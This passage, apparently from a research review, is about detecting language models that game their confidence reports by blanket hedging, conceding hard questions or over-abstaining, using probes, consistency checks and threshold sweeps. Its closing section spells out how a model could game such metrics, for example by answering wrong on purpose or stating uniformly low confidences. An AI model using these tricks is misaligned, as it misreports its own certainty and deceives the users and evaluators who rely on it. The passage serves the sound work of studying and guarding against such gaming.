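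| Model | Coverage at a 25% threshold | Coverage at an 80% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 100% | 50% |
| Blanket hedger | 100% | 0% |
| Conceder | 50% | 50% |
| Over-abstainer | 10% | 10% |

The last two models stand out because they don't respond to the penalty. The hedger's coverage changes the most, so a large change isn't necessarily a good sign. Testing more thresholds would show that the hedger stops giving any answers all at once, just above 0.6. *Good Memory Has ECC* also counts badly formatted and unfinished responses as abstentions, so a change in the number of these could look like a response to the penalty.

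Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, varied the penalty for a wrong answer from 0.1 to 100 points. The models' stated confidence barely changed, which is correct because the penalty doesn't affect how likely an answer is to be right. But their abstention rate, which should have risen with the penalty, barely changed either. On HLE, a set of very hard questions, GPT-5-nano stated an average confidence of 0.51 at penalties of 10 or more. At those penalties it should have declined to answer whenever its confidence was below 0.91, but its decisions to answer or abstain were consistent with its stated confidence only 19% of the time.

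Wang, Zhou and colleagues then had a program decide whether to answer, based on the model's stated confidence. On a scale where a wrong answer loses about 1 point, this reduced GPT-5-nano's average loss from 0.69 to 0.004. All ten models still scored below zero, so they would have done better by refusing every question. The results show considerable overconfidence and a weak link between confidence and decisions, but no sign that the models changed their stated confidence to suit the penalty.

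Other tests have found that models respond only partially to the stated threshold. A statistical analysis in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that raising the threshold by 10 points increased abstention about as much as lowering the model's confidence by 7 points. If the model compared its confidence directly with the threshold, a 10-point change in either would have the same effect. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) cites an earlier test in which GPT-4o declined 47% of questions at a threshold of 10%. That would make sense only if it had less than a 10% chance of answering each of those questions correctly.

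Mentioning abstention may change a model's behaviour whatever the stated penalty, so a good sweep includes a prompt that offers "I don't know" without stating one. It should also describe the same threshold in different ways. A threshold of 0.5 can come from a 1-point penalty for errors or from half a point of credit for abstaining, and the model should make the same decisions under both. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* notes one finding that models respond much more to the credit than to the penalty.

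### Consistency checks

Some checks don't need the correct answers. If a question has only one right answer, a model's confidences in different answers to it shouldn't add up to more than 1. Damani and colleagues sampled several answers to each question, averaged the confidence given to each distinct answer, and added up the averages. On HotpotQA, which the model had trained on, the totals were close to 1. On unfamiliar datasets they were above 1, though lower than those of a model trained only for correctness.

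This check detects a hedger that states too much confidence on hard questions. If it gives three different dates for an event, each with confidence 0.6, the total is 1.8, which is above the limit of 1. A hedger that always states 0.2 passes unless it gives more than five different answers, and a conceder that repeats "Unknown" at confidence 0 always passes. Graders also have to count different wordings of the same answer as one answer, or the total will be too high.

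Damani and colleagues also had the model judge the same answer several times, and its confidence usually varied little. This suggests there is little random noise in the scores, but it doesn't rule out hedging, because a model that hedged consistently would also give the same confidence each time.

A model's confidence should also be consistent across different ways of asking. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* asked five small models for a number from 0 to 100, and 13,121 of the 15,000 responses were 90 or higher. The models could also either answer, gaining 1 point if right and losing 2 if wrong, or pass for 0 points. A model that is at least 90% confident should always answer under this rule, yet the models passed on 26.8% of these questions. Testers should try several wordings before treating an odd pattern of confidence as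 gaming.

### Reading internal states

A model's internal activity may contain information about its answers that its stated confidence leaves out. Researchers look for this information with a probe, a small classifier that learns from thousands of graded answers to predict from that activity whether an answer is correct. Training the probe doesn't change the model.

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) used probes on models that forecast news events. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (Xi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did the same with factual questions, including the EntityQuestions set.

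| Model and task | ECE, stated | ECE, probe | AUROC, stated | AUROC, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B, news events | 0.093 | 0.044 | 0.758 | 0.756 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash, news events | 0.287 | 0.054 | 0.669 | 0.768 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, news events | 0.255 | 0.102 | 0.691 | 0.783 |
| Qwen3-14B, EntityQuestions | 0.529 | 0.014 | 0.812 | 0.913 |

For Eternis-Forecaster, the probe was better calibrated than the model's stated confidence but no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The stated confidence contained about as much information as the probe's reading, but on a distorted scale, with forecasts stated at 0.93 right only 70% of the time. The GLM probes also had higher AUROC, but for GLM-4.7-Flash that advantage was no longer statistically clear after the researchers removed responses whose reasoning had already revealed the answer.

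Probes aren't always better calibrated than a model's stated confidence. On mathematics problems unlike those it was trained on, a Qwen3-8B model trained with DCPO had an expected calibration error of 0.125 after the researchers recalibrated its stated confidence, compared with 0.143 for the probe.

A probe could provide the separate evidence needed to show blanket hedging. If it gave about 0.9 for the hedger's easy answers and 0.3 for its hard ones, the model's constant 0.6 would be leaving out that difference. A probe that judges finished answers would miss the conceder, because "Unknown" is wrong and both the probe and the model would rate it as likely wrong. Testers would have to read the probe before the model answers and use the control's results to estimate whether the model could have answered correctly. Sarfati and colleagues found that probes applied at the end of the prompt, before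 any reasoning, had an AUROC of about 0.76.

A gap between a probe's estimate and the model's stated confidence suggests strategic reporting but doesn't prove it. The probe was trained on thousands of graded answers, while the model may never have learned to turn the same internal activity into a number. Stated confidence may also reflect how ready the model is to commit to an answer, as Kumaran found.

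The probe may also be picking up features of the question. In 9 of 11 factual tests in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, a classifier given only the question's wording did at least as well as a probe at the earliest layer where the probe was informative. These probes predicted whether the model's repeated answers would disagree, not whether they were right. Xi and colleagues found that their probe mostly identified which questions a model could answer. Among different answers to the same question, its AUROC was only about 0.65.

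Xi and colleagues also tried to close the gap by replacing the confidence in a model's own sample responses with the probe's reading, then training the base version of the model on those responses. For Qwen3-14B, ECE on unfamiliar questions fell from 0.542 to 0.113. This fits the idea that the original model had never learned to report its internal signal, but the same training could also remove a strategic habit.

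Stronger evidence would come from training copies of one model with different rewards, including one that favours hedging. If the probe readings stayed similar while each copy's stated confidence moved in the direction its reward favoured, the reward would be the likely cause of the shift. This still wouldn't show that the model had a plan.

Reading the model's written reasoning is a weaker test. Sarfati and colleagues removed one news article at a time from Eternis-Forecaster's prompts. The forecast moved by more than 5 percentage points in 460 cases, but in 107 of them the reasoning changed no more than it would by chance. A larger version of the model also stated almost the same confidence when made to answer without reasoning. Reasoning that doesn't mention the score is therefore poor evidence that the score had no influence.

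### Choosing tests and keeping them out of the reward

| Form of gaming | Smallest useful set of tests | Result that reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Blanket hedging in numbers | AUROC of stated confidence, and AUROC of a probe or of agreement among repeated answers | Stated confidence separates right from wrong answers much less well than the other signal |
| Blanket hedging in words | Paired questions with and without an answer, with a separate count of hedged responses | The model adds similar caveats to both versions, including when it knows the answer |
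| Conceding hard questions | Accuracy by difficulty against a correctness-only control, and a request for a best guess without a confidence | Accuracy is low mainly on hard questions and recovers when the model gives a best guess |
| Over-abstention | Coverage at a stated threshold, and repeated forced answers to the declined questions | Forced accuracy is above the threshold for a group of similar questions |

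Several of these tests would stop working if a developer used them as rewards. A model that is always right and always certain has a resolution of zero. It could raise its resolution to the maximum of 0.25 by deliberately getting half the questions wrong and stating that those answers are wrong. Rewarding AUROC would also favour obvious failures. A model rewarded for low risk on the questions it answers could answer only the easiest ones, and a model penalised for confidences that add up to more than 1 could state a low confidence for everything.

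Forced answers are especially risky to use as a reward, because a model that loses points for correctly answering a question it had declined can avoid the loss by getting the forced answer wrong. Rewarding a model for answering fewer questions when the penalty for wrong answers is higher has a similar flaw, since the model could earn the reward by declining questions at random.

A probe could also become less useful if training rewarded the model for a good probe reading, because the model might change its internal activity without becoming more accurate. Xi and colleagues reduced this risk by using a fixed probe to label the original model's responses before training another model.

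A model can't improve its area under the risk–coverage curve by conceding, which means replacing an answer that might be right with one that is certainly wrong. But the area depends only on the order of the confidences, so a model could state 0.02 for easy questions and 0.01 for hard ones without hurting its score. Points with a stated penalty for wrong answers and the correctness-minus-Brier reward are both safer, as long as every question is scored and the grader is reliable.
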